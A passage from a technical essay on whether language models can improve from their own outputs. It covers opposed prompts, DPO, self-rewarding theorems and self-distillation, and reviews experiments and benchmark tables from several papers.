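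They found the same effect in a realistic setting, when they tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more reliably. For each request they drew two answers from the model itself, and a judge preferred refusals to compliance. Because the models were already fairly safe, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike, by a measure based on the model's internal representations, prevented the drop.

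A later paper, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026), traces part of the problem to the loss itself. DPO is derived from a penalty for moving away from the starting model on any answer, but the paper proves that the same loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best solution cuts every answer in the data to at most $1/e$, about 37%, of its original probability. Minimising the loss on limited data therefore does not determine which of the two problems the model solves. RLCD, which uses a reward model and reinforcement learning, should be less exposed to this failure because its penalty applies to whatever the model writes during training. However, it depends on the reward model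 being right about answers unlike those it learned from.

A common remedy adds a second term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely. In one set of runs in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which uses such a term, the chosen answers' scores stayed within about 0.07 of zero while the rejected answers' scores fell to −14.2, so the model learned almost entirely by moving away from the rejected answers. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, adding such a term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but removing pairs whose two answers were similar raised it more.

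Opposed prompts should reduce the danger because they tend to produce clearly different answers. But a model that is already well behaved may refuse when told to be harmful, leaving a pair of two refusals. Liu and colleagues argue that their method can still improve aligned models because the rejected answer only has to be less safe than the chosen one, not dangerous. They are right in the ideal case, but with finite data, two refusals that differ slightly in tone are the kind of pair that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less safe. A designer working with an aligned model therefore has good reason to discard such pairs before training.

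## Whether a model can learn from its own output

When one model writes both answers in every preference pair, the training data contain nothing that the model could not already produce. The formula for opposed prompts shows that training can still amplify a contrast between better and worse answers, but that contrast can come only from the prompts and the model itself.

### The objection as a theorem

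The most rigorous version of this doubt rests on the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much learning $B$ reduces one's uncertainty about $A$. Its unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Suppose that $A$ can affect $C$ only by way of $B$, which mathematicians write as $A\to B\to C$. Then

$$I(A;C)\le I(A;B)$$

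Nobody can learn more about the wording of a smudged letter from a photocopy than from the letter itself, however good the copier.

Now let $A$ be the designer's aims, $P$ the prompts, $Q$ the queries, $M_0$ the starting model, $D$ the preference pairs and $M_1$ the trained model. The aims reach the pairs only through the prompts, the choice of queries and the choice of model, so

$$I(A;M_1)\;\le\; I(A;D,M_0)\;\le\; I(A;P,Q,M_0)$$

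Generating the answers involves random draws, but these are unrelated to the designer's aims and add no information about them.

A designer building an assistant for a clinic might have three preferences: whether answers are short or detailed, whether they are worded for patients or staff, and whether they name over-the-counter medicines. If all the combinations are equally likely, the preferences amount to three bits. A positive prompt that asks only for "a helpful response for patients" supplies one of those bits, even if it is used to generate a million pairs. The trained model's own tendencies will determine how long its answers are and whether they name medicines. If the designer reads some answers and rewrites the prompts, as the RLCD team did, the new prompts add information, and the inequality then applies to them instead.

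The same argument applies to facts. If $A$ is some state of the world, the trained model cannot contain more information about $A$ than the prompts, queries and starting model together contained.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applies the inequality to single answers. Let $X$ be the query, $Y$ the answer the user wants and $\hat Y$ the answer the model gives. Then $I(\hat Y;Y)\le I(X;Y)$. Dividing both sides by $H(Y)$, the total uncertainty about $Y$, gives a "reliability ceiling" of $I(X;Y)/H(Y)$.

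$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

When a query determines its answer, as in arithmetic or formal proof, $R^*$ is 1. A model that currently gets most such questions wrong is not failing for lack of information, so the inequality still permits it to reach perfect performance.

The inequality therefore limits less than it seems to. It bounds information, but quality also depends on how well the model uses that information. For example, the number 8,051 completely determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, yet most people would need a while to find them. The bound also covers the combined information in the prompts and the model, and the formula has no term for the designer's skill.

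### Training as stored search

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept the same objection in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They suggest that a model has "hidden knowledge" that takes a lot of computation to reach, and that the gain from self-training comes from reducing that computation.

Their theory needs a self-reward, a score for answers that comes from the starting model alone. It could be the model's verdict as a judge, a measure of its confidence, or simply the probability it assigns to the whole answer. They call any training that shifts a model towards answers with a high self-reward "sharpening". For their theorems they use the simplest case,

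$$r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)=\log \pi_0(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to query $x$.

A model can fail to find its own most likely answer because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it begins with "The" 60% of the time and with "A" 40% of the time. After "The" it splits evenly between three continuations, and after "A" it always continues in the same way. The answer that begins with "A" has a probability of 40% and each of the others 20%, yet choosing the most likely word at every step leads to one of the others. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows a fast general method.

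One remedy is to draw many answers and keep the one with the highest score. If the best-scoring answer turns up once in 50 draws on average, 50 draws will include it 64% of the time and 200 draws 98% of the time. Drawing 200 answers for every query takes a lot of compute, but a model trained on the highest-scoring answers can then produce such answers in a single attempt. Huang and colleagues tried the search with 50 draws on six tasks and seven models, and it often beat choosing the most likely word at each step. They also trained on the highest-scoring answers for some of these combinations of task and model, which helped too.

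The theorems hold only under certain conditions. The starting model must already give its best-scoring answer reasonably often. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the best-scoring answer to $x$. It is 50 if that answer always has a probability of one in 50. In the hardest cases, the number of samples that any such method needs grows almost in proportion to this coefficient. The network must also be able to represent the improved behaviour. Their version of DPO, which compares two answers per query, additionally needs a clear margin between the best answer and the runner-up, and the data required grow with the inverse square of that margin. A variant that deliberately explores unusual answers can get by with poorer coverage when the family of models has suitable structure.

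With opposed prompts, the reward derived earlier, $\log P_+-\log P_-$, also comes entirely from the starting model's probabilities, but the designer's phrases determine which contrast it measures. Coverage matters here too. If an excellent answer appears once in 1,000 attempts under the positive prompt, 40,000 pairs will contain about 40 excellent answers.

These conditions concern whether the trained model reaches the answer that the starting model scores highest, and they don't guarantee that this answer is good. Huang and colleagues assume that it is, and they have some evidence. When Phi-3.5-Mini answered competition mathematics problems, its correct solutions tended to have higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. But where a popular misconception has a higher probability than the correct answer, sharpening will make the misconception more frequent.

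### When a model recognises more than it can produce

A self-reward is useful to the extent that a model judges answers better than it writes them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) formalizes this difference as the generation-verification gap. The model writes answers and scores them, and those with high scores get more weight. The gap is the average quality after reweighting minus the average quality before.

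Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, as a judge, accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. For every hundred questions, it accepts 32 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. So 64% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 24 percentage points over the original 40%. The gap would be zero if the judge accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, however confident its verdicts, and negative if it preferred its own typical mistakes.

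According to *Mind the Gap*, small models often have no positive gap, and a relative version of the gap grows with the computing power used to pretrain the model. The gap shrinks to about zero within a few rounds of self-training. Most of the models do not improve on questions that only require retrieving a fact.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, help explain that last result. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. In every model family, the ability to confirm a fact appeared before the ability to state it, and lasted better through later training on unrelated material. Early on, a model could often confirm a fact that it almost never produced. This is a kind of hidden knowledge, but self-training has little access to it unless someone supplies candidate answers, because the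 model has to produce the right answer before it can approve it.

Davidson and colleagues found the same order in much larger models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which they asked about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers between 2002 and 2024. When the web contained little about an event, the models could neither state nor confirm the result. With more coverage they could confirm it but not state it, and with still more they could do both. Self-training can therefore help mainly in the middle case, where a model can confirm a result that it can't yet state.

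They distinguish such factual gaps from computational ones, such as finding the factors of 8,051, and from aesthetic ones, where a reader recognises good writing but cannot produce it. Opposed prompts usually target harmlessness and helpfulness, which involve all three kinds of gap. The aesthetic part is the hardest to measure against an outside standard.

It is unclear whether the judge improves along with the writer. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, across six benchmarks. But training models to solve problems did not bring a corresponding improvement in self-judgement. If the writer improves and the judge does not, that would explain why the gap between them closes after a few rounds.

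### What the guarantees for self-rewarding models measure

A self-rewarding model trains in rounds, each using scores from the latest version of the model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about this loop. In round $t$, the current model $\pi_t$ writes $n$ pairs of answers, the reward is $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, and a DPO-like step produces $\pi_{t+1}$. The paper describes the starting model by $\kappa_0$, the average of one divided by the probability of the model's top answer, which is the coverage coefficient under another name.

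Their first result concerns a single round. In the hardest cases, whatever the training method,

$$\Pr_x\!\Big[\pi_1(y_1^*(x)\mid x)\le \tfrac12\Big]\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $y_1^*(x)$ is the new model's own top answer, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose between, and the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The left side is the share of queries on which the new model gives its top answer no more than half the time. For long answers, $\kappa_0$ can be enormous. If each of 100 successive words in the top answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 37,600.

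The second result covers $T$ rounds:

$$\Pr_x\!\Big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\Big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{a+b_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n},\qquad a=1/\sqrt c,\qquad b_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\,\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability of any top answer across all queries and rounds, and $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in log-probability between a top answer and its runner-up. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of pairs halves it. The term $b_T$, which contains the influence of the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues see this as the reason self-rewarding works even from a poor start.

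Their own definitions weaken that reading. The minimum $c$ includes round zero, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and the decaying term is never larger than the one that remains. Removing the decaying term entirely would therefore at most halve the bound. A poor start also still affects the bound through $c$. With the 100-word answers above, $1/\sqrt c$ is at least 194. Even with a generous margin of $\gamma=1$ and with $\delta=\tfrac12$, the bound drops below 100% only at about 150,000 pairs per round, ignoring the hidden constants.

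A larger problem is that the theorem does not measure quality against any outside standard. It defines success as the final model consistently giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, $y_T^*(x)$. Huang and colleagues at least tie success to the starting model's top answer, whereas here the target may change from round to round. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit any external preference.

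Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia says "Sydney" 55% of the time and "Canberra" 45% of the time. With equal weight on the reward and on staying near the current model, an ideal round of training squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%. "Sydney" rises to 60% after one round, 83% after three and 99.8% after five. The training has gone very well by the theorem's measure, but accuracy has fallen from 45% to 0.2%. If the starting percentages were swapped, the same procedure would raise accuracy to 99.8%. The theorem shows that the loop can make a model's answers more consistent, but whether they also become more accurate depends on which answers were more likely at the start.

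### Two closed-loop tests

An experiment can measure quality from outside while keeping the training loop closed. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is which from their statements. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and the number of possible assignments doubles with each added person, from four for two people to 256 for eight.

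The model received puzzles with two or three people, without the solutions. It wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged every answer 16 times. An answer counted as right if at least 60% of the judgments were favourable, as wrong if at least 60% were unfavourable, and was otherwise discarded. Qi and colleagues also tried other thresholds. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of supposedly right and wrong answers. For comparison, they ran the same training with labels from the true solutions. The tests used new puzzles with two to eight people.

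In some runs the model also revised rejected answers using its own criticism, and in others it trained first on small puzzles and then on puzzles with four or five people. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved. The last column shows the gain from self-training as a share of the gain from training on true labels.

| Model and self-training method | Before | Self-training | True labels | Share of gain |
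|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, judging only | 7.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B, judging only | 31.0 | 40.7 | 46.6 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 4B, judging and revising | 31.0 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 4B, small puzzles then larger ones | 31.0 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B, judging only | 47.5 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B, judging and revising | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judging only | 17.3 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 16% |

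A model can learn from its own output, sometimes substantially. The 87% figure is slightly inflated because the run with true labels had no revisions. The smallest model barely improved, and its accuracy fell at three of the four thresholds. It accepted 32% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its labels were close to random. The 4B model was a better judge, accepting 52% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones. After a round of self-training, these figures were 62% and 18%, so in this case the model's judging improved along with its writing.

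Each additional round of self-training helped less. The 4B model reached 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. Adding a round with true labels raised the model to 53.2% after one round of self-training and to 52.6% after two. The order of supervision also mattered. Self-training on small puzzles followed by true labels on larger ones reached 53.3%, as high as using true labels throughout, but true labels followed by self-training reached only 48.0%.

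Qi and colleagues also measured the share of puzzles that the 4B model solved at least once in 32 attempts. This share was 78.0% before training and 78.8% after three rounds, although single-attempt accuracy rose by 13 points. Self-training made the model find solutions more often for puzzles it could already solve, but hardly extended the range of puzzles it could solve, as the sharpening account predicts. They made this comparison only for self-trained models, so it does not show whether training on true labels would have extended the range.

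The gains were smaller on open-ended problems. After training on 20,000 mixed reasoning problems, the 4B model's score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on competition mathematics questions and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on school arithmetic. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model judges long free-form solutions poorly.

The experiment tests the broad claim that a closed loop can improve a model's performance on an outside measure. It does not test labelling by prompt, because the labels come from a model judging finished answers. Knights and knaves puzzles suit the loop because each one contains all the information needed to solve it.

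Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, tested a loop without that advantage. Their learner is a program search, not a language model. It tries to identify the hidden rule that generates a string of zeros and ones by choosing among 11,250 simple rules. It starts with eight true digits and receives one more digit in each of 14 cycles. In the closed loop, the learner's current best rule supplies the new digit. In a second version, an outside check reveals the true digit at a random position. In a third, the check reveals the true digit at the position where the learner is least certain. Zenil and colleagues then measured how well the learner predicted 64 further digits for each of 48 hidden rules.

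The closed loop ended at an accuracy of 0.538, little better than chance and about where it began, and the learner found the exact rule in only 2% of cases. With random outside checks, accuracy rose to 0.990 and the learner found 87.5% of the rules. With checks at the most uncertain positions, accuracy reached 1.000 and it found all of them. In all three versions, the learner's rule agreed perfectly with the digits it had accepted, so internal agreement did not show which version was working.

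The task is tiny and artificial, and its design nearly guarantees the result. Eight binary digits can form only 256 patterns, so on average at least 44 of the 11,250 rules fit any given start. A digit predicted by the current rule can never contradict that rule. The learner also has no partly accessible knowledge for training to bring out. The experiment isolates the case where the data-processing inequality fully applies, because the missing information lies outside the loop and no amount of internal work can recover it.

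### New facts and unstated aims

Opposed prompts cannot teach a model facts that neither the prompts nor the starting model contains, so the objection holds for those facts. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a medicine after the model's training text is collected, the model will give the old dose under both prompts, and no pair will correct it. Even a model that has seen the new figure may be an unreliable judge. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on changed versions of their invented facts, the models stated the new answers but often confirmed both old and new answers as correct.

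A model also cannot recover aims that the designer never expressed, though it may guess them. Suppose nine designers in ten want short answers, and the model has learned this from its training text. Its short answers will suit nine in ten of the designers who don't mention length, but it has no information about which kind of designer it is working for. More preference pairs written under the same prompts will not help the tenth. Majumdar distinguishes gaps of this kind, which the designer can close by adding a sentence to the prompt, from subjective ones, which have no fixed right answer.

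The trained model and the prompted model draw on the same prompts and the same starting model, so the inequality does not rule out either one answering better than the other. It also does not limit the trained model to what the designer could write or judge, since the bound includes the model's knowledge whether or not the designer shares it. It is harder for the model to serve the designer's aims better than the written specification does, because it has to fill the gaps with what people usually want, which helps only as far as this designer wants the same.

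## Experiments comparing the trained model with the prompted model

Under the formula for opposed prompts, the trained model can outperform the prompted one, and the data-processing inequality does not rule this out. Liu and colleagues compared the two for DLMA, using Llama 2 7B and queries from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of answers. The trained model answered without a prompt, while the starting model answered under the positive prompt, which describes an AI that follows strict ethical guidelines. GPT-4 preferred the trained model in 47% of cases and the prompted model in 18%, and declared a tie in 35%.

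Those figures make a margin of 29 percentage points, although the paper's text reports an improvement "exceeding 9%", possibly because a digit was dropped. Elsewhere in the paper, one row of win, loss and tie rates adds up to 110%, so individual figures may be unreliable. Against the starting model without a prompt, the trained model won 55% of comparisons and lost 8%. The positive prompt therefore recovered part of the gain from training, but far from all of it.

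The result covers one prompt, one model and one set of queries, and GPT-4 was the only judge. Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4 against people, who agreed with it on 87.4% of 1,000 pairs. But those pairs came from opposed prompts, and answers from a trained and a prompted model are probably harder to tell apart. The judge's instructions also covered helpfulness and level of detail, which are not in the positive prompt. A prompt for safe, helpful and detailed answers might have narrowed the gap, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

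### Against a model trained to imitate the prompted one

Yang and colleagues did not compare RLCD with the prompted model. Their closest baseline is context distillation, in which they trained LLaMA-7B to imitate the answers it had written under RLCD's positive prompts. DLMA's results suggest that context distillation is a fair substitute for the prompted model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, excluding ties, DLMA won 74% of its comparisons with context distillation and 72% of its comparisons with the prompted model.

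For each test, human raters compared 200 pairs of answers on an eight-point scale. Yang and colleagues converted the ratings so that the two models' scores add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie. GPT-4 picked a winner in 1,000 pairs. The table gives the results when LLaMA-7B wrote the training data, with RLCD's figure first wherever there are two. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or word fragments.

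| Queries and what the judges compared | Human scores | GPT-4 preferred RLCD | Average length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness queries, harmlessness | 4.51 to 4.49 | 69.7% | 66.5 and 26.5 |
| Harmlessness queries, helpfulness | 4.69 to 4.31 | 67.7% | 66.5 and 26.5 |
| Helpfulness queries, helpfulness | 5.73 to 3.27 | 89.5% | 118.0 and 34.1 |
| Story premises, quality of outline | 5.67 to 3.33 | 71.8% | 115.9 and 80.7 |

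On harmlessness, the human ratings were almost tied, while GPT-4's judgments produced a clear winner. Both results can be true, because a model that often wins by a little and seldom loses by a lot can come out level on average ratings. GPT-4 may also favor a particular kind of refusal. RLCD's answers to these queries had become repetitive, which a rater who sees one answer at a time has no reason to penalize. In a sample of 10,000 words, 66% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 92% for context distillation and 95% for the starting model.

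On helpfulness, both kinds of judges strongly preferred RLCD, but its answers were also more than three times as long. Asked what Thomas Edison invented, the context-distilled model replied "The light bulb." The RLCD model wrote a paragraph of over a hundred words, which was far more informative but wrongly credited Edison with the video camera. Yang and colleagues argue that longer answers may simply be more helpful, and that seems reasonable for a question like this. But the evaluation did not correct for length, so we can't tell whether the judges preferred better content or just more of it. If the positive prompt produced slightly longer answers than the negative one, training would have amplified that difference, as it would any other side effect of the prompts.

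The other rows suggest that length explains only part of the raters' preferences. RLCD's answers to the harmlessness queries were two and a half times as long as those of the model trained to imitate the prompted model, yet the human raters had no preference. Its story outlines were less than one and a half times as long, and the raters preferred them by almost as much as they preferred its answers to the helpfulness queries. The outlines are therefore the best evidence in this set that RLCD produced better text than imitating the prompted model did.

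Scores from two reward models also favor RLCD and DLMA over context distillation. The reward model that Yang and colleagues had trained on human preferences gave RLCD an average of 1.43 on harmlessness and 0.98 on helpfulness, compared with 0.80 and −0.19 for context distillation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those gaps mean RLCD would win roughly 65% of comparisons on harmlessness and 76% on helpfulness. Liu and colleagues used a public model that scores harm, so lower scores are safer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the starting model scored 6.28, context distillation 3.58 and DLMA 1.92.

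Yang and colleagues repeated their tests with training data from LLaMA-30B, but the model they trained was still LLaMA-7B. People again rated the two methods nearly level on harmlessness, at 4.80 to 4.20, and clearly favoured RLCD on helpfulness, at 5.72 to 3.28. These runs compare two ways of learning from a larger model, so they provide little evidence on whether a trained model can outperform the same model when prompted.

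### What the two prompts add

A pair of answers generated from opposed prompts differs from ordinary AI feedback in how the model writes the answers and how the pair is labeled. Yang and colleagues varied each of these.

In one control, Yang and colleagues used the positive prompt for both answers and let LLaMA-7B judge which was better. If the positive wording alone explained RLCD's success, RLCD's lead over this control should have been much smaller than its lead when both answers came from the plain query. The leads were about the same. GPT-4 preferred RLCD to the control in 81.2% of harmlessness comparisons and 89.9% of helpfulness comparisons, against 84.8% and 85.4% with the plain query. Yang and colleagues conclude that the contrast between the prompts matters and the positive wording by itself does not. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the control also replaced RLCD's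 labels with LLaMA-7B's judgments. Those judgments agreed with the separate reward model barely more often than chance on helpfulness and less often than chance on harmlessness. With labels that poor, even an excellent positive prompt would have had little chance of improving the trained model.

The relabelling test is cleaner because it changed only the labels. Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's answers and relabelled each finished pair using the model's own judgement. The next table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the original labels.

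| Comparison | LLaMA-7B wrote and judged | LLaMA-30B wrote and judged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness on harmlessness queries | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The smaller model could write a better and a worse answer on request but could not reliably tell them apart afterwards, so the designer's choice of prompt supplied information that the model lacked as a judge. At the larger size, the judge's labels did as well as the prompt-based labels on conversation and better on outlines, presumably because the judge identified cases where the positive prompt had produced the worse outline. Labelling by prompt thus looks most valuable when the model is a poor judge, and a stronger model can improve on the designer's labels.

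Liu and colleagues found a similar order of importance. When both answers in DLMA's training pairs came from the same prompt, the resulting model won 24% of comparisons against full DLMA and lost 53%. Dropping the probability check on each pair did less harm. That model won 17% and lost 30%, and more than half the comparisons were ties.

### Preferring the better of two weak answers

Opposed prompts change many features of an answer at once, so it is hard to tell what the model learned from the contrast. Geng and colleagues studied one countable feature, the number of bold section headings. They prepared answers with fixed numbers of headings and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct either to imitate them or, using DPO, to prefer some to others. They then counted the headings in its answers to new queries.

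| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

In the preference runs, every training answer had fewer headings than the model already produced. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers reduced its number of headings towards three, while training it to prefer them to two-heading answers increased the number nearly fourteenfold. The last two rows rule out the possibility that DPO always adds headings. Preference training can therefore move a model far beyond both answers in its pairs, in the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one.

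The trained model can also go much too far. At 81 headings, it was turning nearly every word into a heading, which no designer would want. The preference pairs ranked three headings above two but contained nothing about where to stop. Counting headings makes the excess obvious, but too much caution or enthusiasm would be harder to notice, especially for a judge who likes both.

Geng and colleagues then tested for gains in general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both answered 50,000 queries. Training the larger model to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it with the preference labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. This setup resembles the last row of the worked example on opposed prompts, where the chosen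 answers are the model's own and all the new information comes from the rejected answers.

The gain of 0.4 points is small and could shrink or vanish in a second training run. Scores rose on seven benchmarks and fell by 1.3 points on one, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Half of the total improvement came from a test of following instructions. The fall in scores under reversed labels makes chance a less likely explanation, but the results only modestly support the idea that a model's general ability can exceed the level of its own answers.

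Larger gains appeared when other models wrote both answers. For example, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B to answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its average score over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, while Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges chat answers, its score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, about twice that of Qwen 2.5 3B. On school arithmetic, a model trained on answers from two small Llama models rose from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the better of those two scored only 75.7%.

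One experiment tested how wide the quality gap should be by training Tülu-3-8B-SFT separately on preference data from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o had scored 10,000 answers from every model on a scale from 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the gap between chosen and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. If that figure also applies to pairs of prompts, a designer who has reached that gap may have little to gain from a negative prompt that produces even worse answers.

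Two of the 21 sets made the student worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model, and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. During this training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most damage when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. This is less of a risk when a model writes both answers itself.

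All of these experiments use constructed answers or two different models. They show that DPO can move a model beyond its chosen answers, which the DLMA and RLCD results depend on. But they leave open how often two prompt phrases produce a difference as clean as the one between two headings and three.

### When the prompted model teaches its unprompted self

Research from 2026 shows that a model trained with the positive prompt alone can outperform the prompted model, so the negative prompt is not essential for doing so. Most of this research uses on-policy self-distillation, in which the same model acts as both student and teacher (*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, 2026). The student gets only the query and generates an answer. The teacher gets the query, some extra context and the student's answer, and computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in that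 answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, used system prompts as the extra context. For an answer of $n$ tokens, their loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t\,\|\,q_t\big)$$

where $p_t$ stands for the student's probabilities for token $t$, given the query and the answer so far, and $q_t$ for the teacher's, given the system prompt as well. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model. Ordinary context distillation trains on answers that the teacher wrote. Here the student writes them, so it gets corrections at the points where it actually goes wrong.

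The prompts came from earlier work that had optimised them for each task, which reduces the concern that the trained model was only beating a carelessly written prompt. The two tasks were answering multiple-choice medical questions and deciding whether a text is offensive or hateful (called safety). Both have known answers, so the results do not depend on a judge's taste. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

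| Model and task | No prompt | Prompted | Context distillation | On-policy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

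In all six rows, both kinds of student scored higher than their prompted teacher model. The on-policy students scored 4 to 14 points higher.

Part of the margin is an artefact of how the trained model's score was chosen. Ye and colleagues saved the student every two steps over 50 training steps and reported the average of the three versions that scored highest on the test questions. With 500 questions, chance alone moves a score near 75% by about two points in either direction. Picking the best three of 25 versions could therefore raise the average by up to roughly three points without any real improvement, and the prompted model had no such advantage. Correcting for this would remove most of the smallest gaps in the table, but it cannot account for gaps of ten points or more.

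What the students learned beyond the prompt is less clear. They practised on queries like those in the test, which Ye and colleagues mention as an extra source of learning. This practice may have taught them something as mundane as giving a usable verdict. Llama-3.2-3B without a prompt was right on only 30.7% of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing, so it probably often failed to give one. A prompt would usually fix this, and training nearly always would. The loss also trains a student to concentrate on the teacher's most likely continuations, so the student may give the teacher's best answer more consistently than the teacher does. This sharpening can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary context distillation also outperformed the prompted model, and its loss spreads probability more widely.

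Distilling a model into itself without added context seems to achieve nothing. In *Instruct, Not Answer*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to translate logic puzzles into formulas, which a solver program then used to find the answer. When they distilled the model into itself with no added context, its accuracy went from 53.3% to 53.4% on one dataset, from 56.7% to 54.7% on another and from 67.0% to 67.2% on a third.

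Ye and colleagues also let a model write its own prompt. The model solved some problems, drew general lessons from its solutions without seeing the correct answers, and listed them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics rose from 75.0% to 77.6% with such a list in its prompt, and a student trained without the list reached 79.7%. In a small navigation game, Qwen3-1.7B scored 6.3% without a list, 20.2% with its own list, and 26.5% after training, though the last figure varied by more than six points between lists. The prompt designer wrote only the instruction to draw lessons, so here very little human wording led to a trained model that outperformed the prompted one.

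In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang and colleagues used teachers that were copies of the student already improved by reinforcement learning. With plain on-policy distillation, the student closely matched the teacher's accuracy rather than exceeding it. The student did better than the teacher in all their settings when they multiplied the step from starting model to teacher by 1.25, but at 1.5 training could become unstable. Ye and colleagues' results probably differ because a prompted teacher follows its prompt only some of the time, so the student can learn to do the same thing more reliably. A teacher trained on the task has already made that improvement.

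A weak model may even get worse when given an instruction. Yu and colleagues found that the small Qwen model often gave one concept several names in its formulas, such as "like" and "likes", which caused problems for the solver. On one dataset, adding a sentence to the model's own prompt that forbade this lowered its chance of four correct attempts in a row by 2.0 points. Adding the same sentence to the prompt of a larger teacher, Qwen3-4B, raised the student's score by 13.0 points compared with distillation from that teacher without the sentence. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the gain was only 3.3 points. The larger teachers have skills of their own, so these gains don't come from the student alone. But the experiment shows that the prompted model can be a weak baseline, and outperforming it means little if the small model cannot act on its positive prompt.

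### What the extra context has to contain

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains the method's success by arguing that a model given a worked solution can judge the next step of an attempt better than it could produce that step unaided. If so, the quality of the context should matter a good deal, but the evidence for this is mixed.

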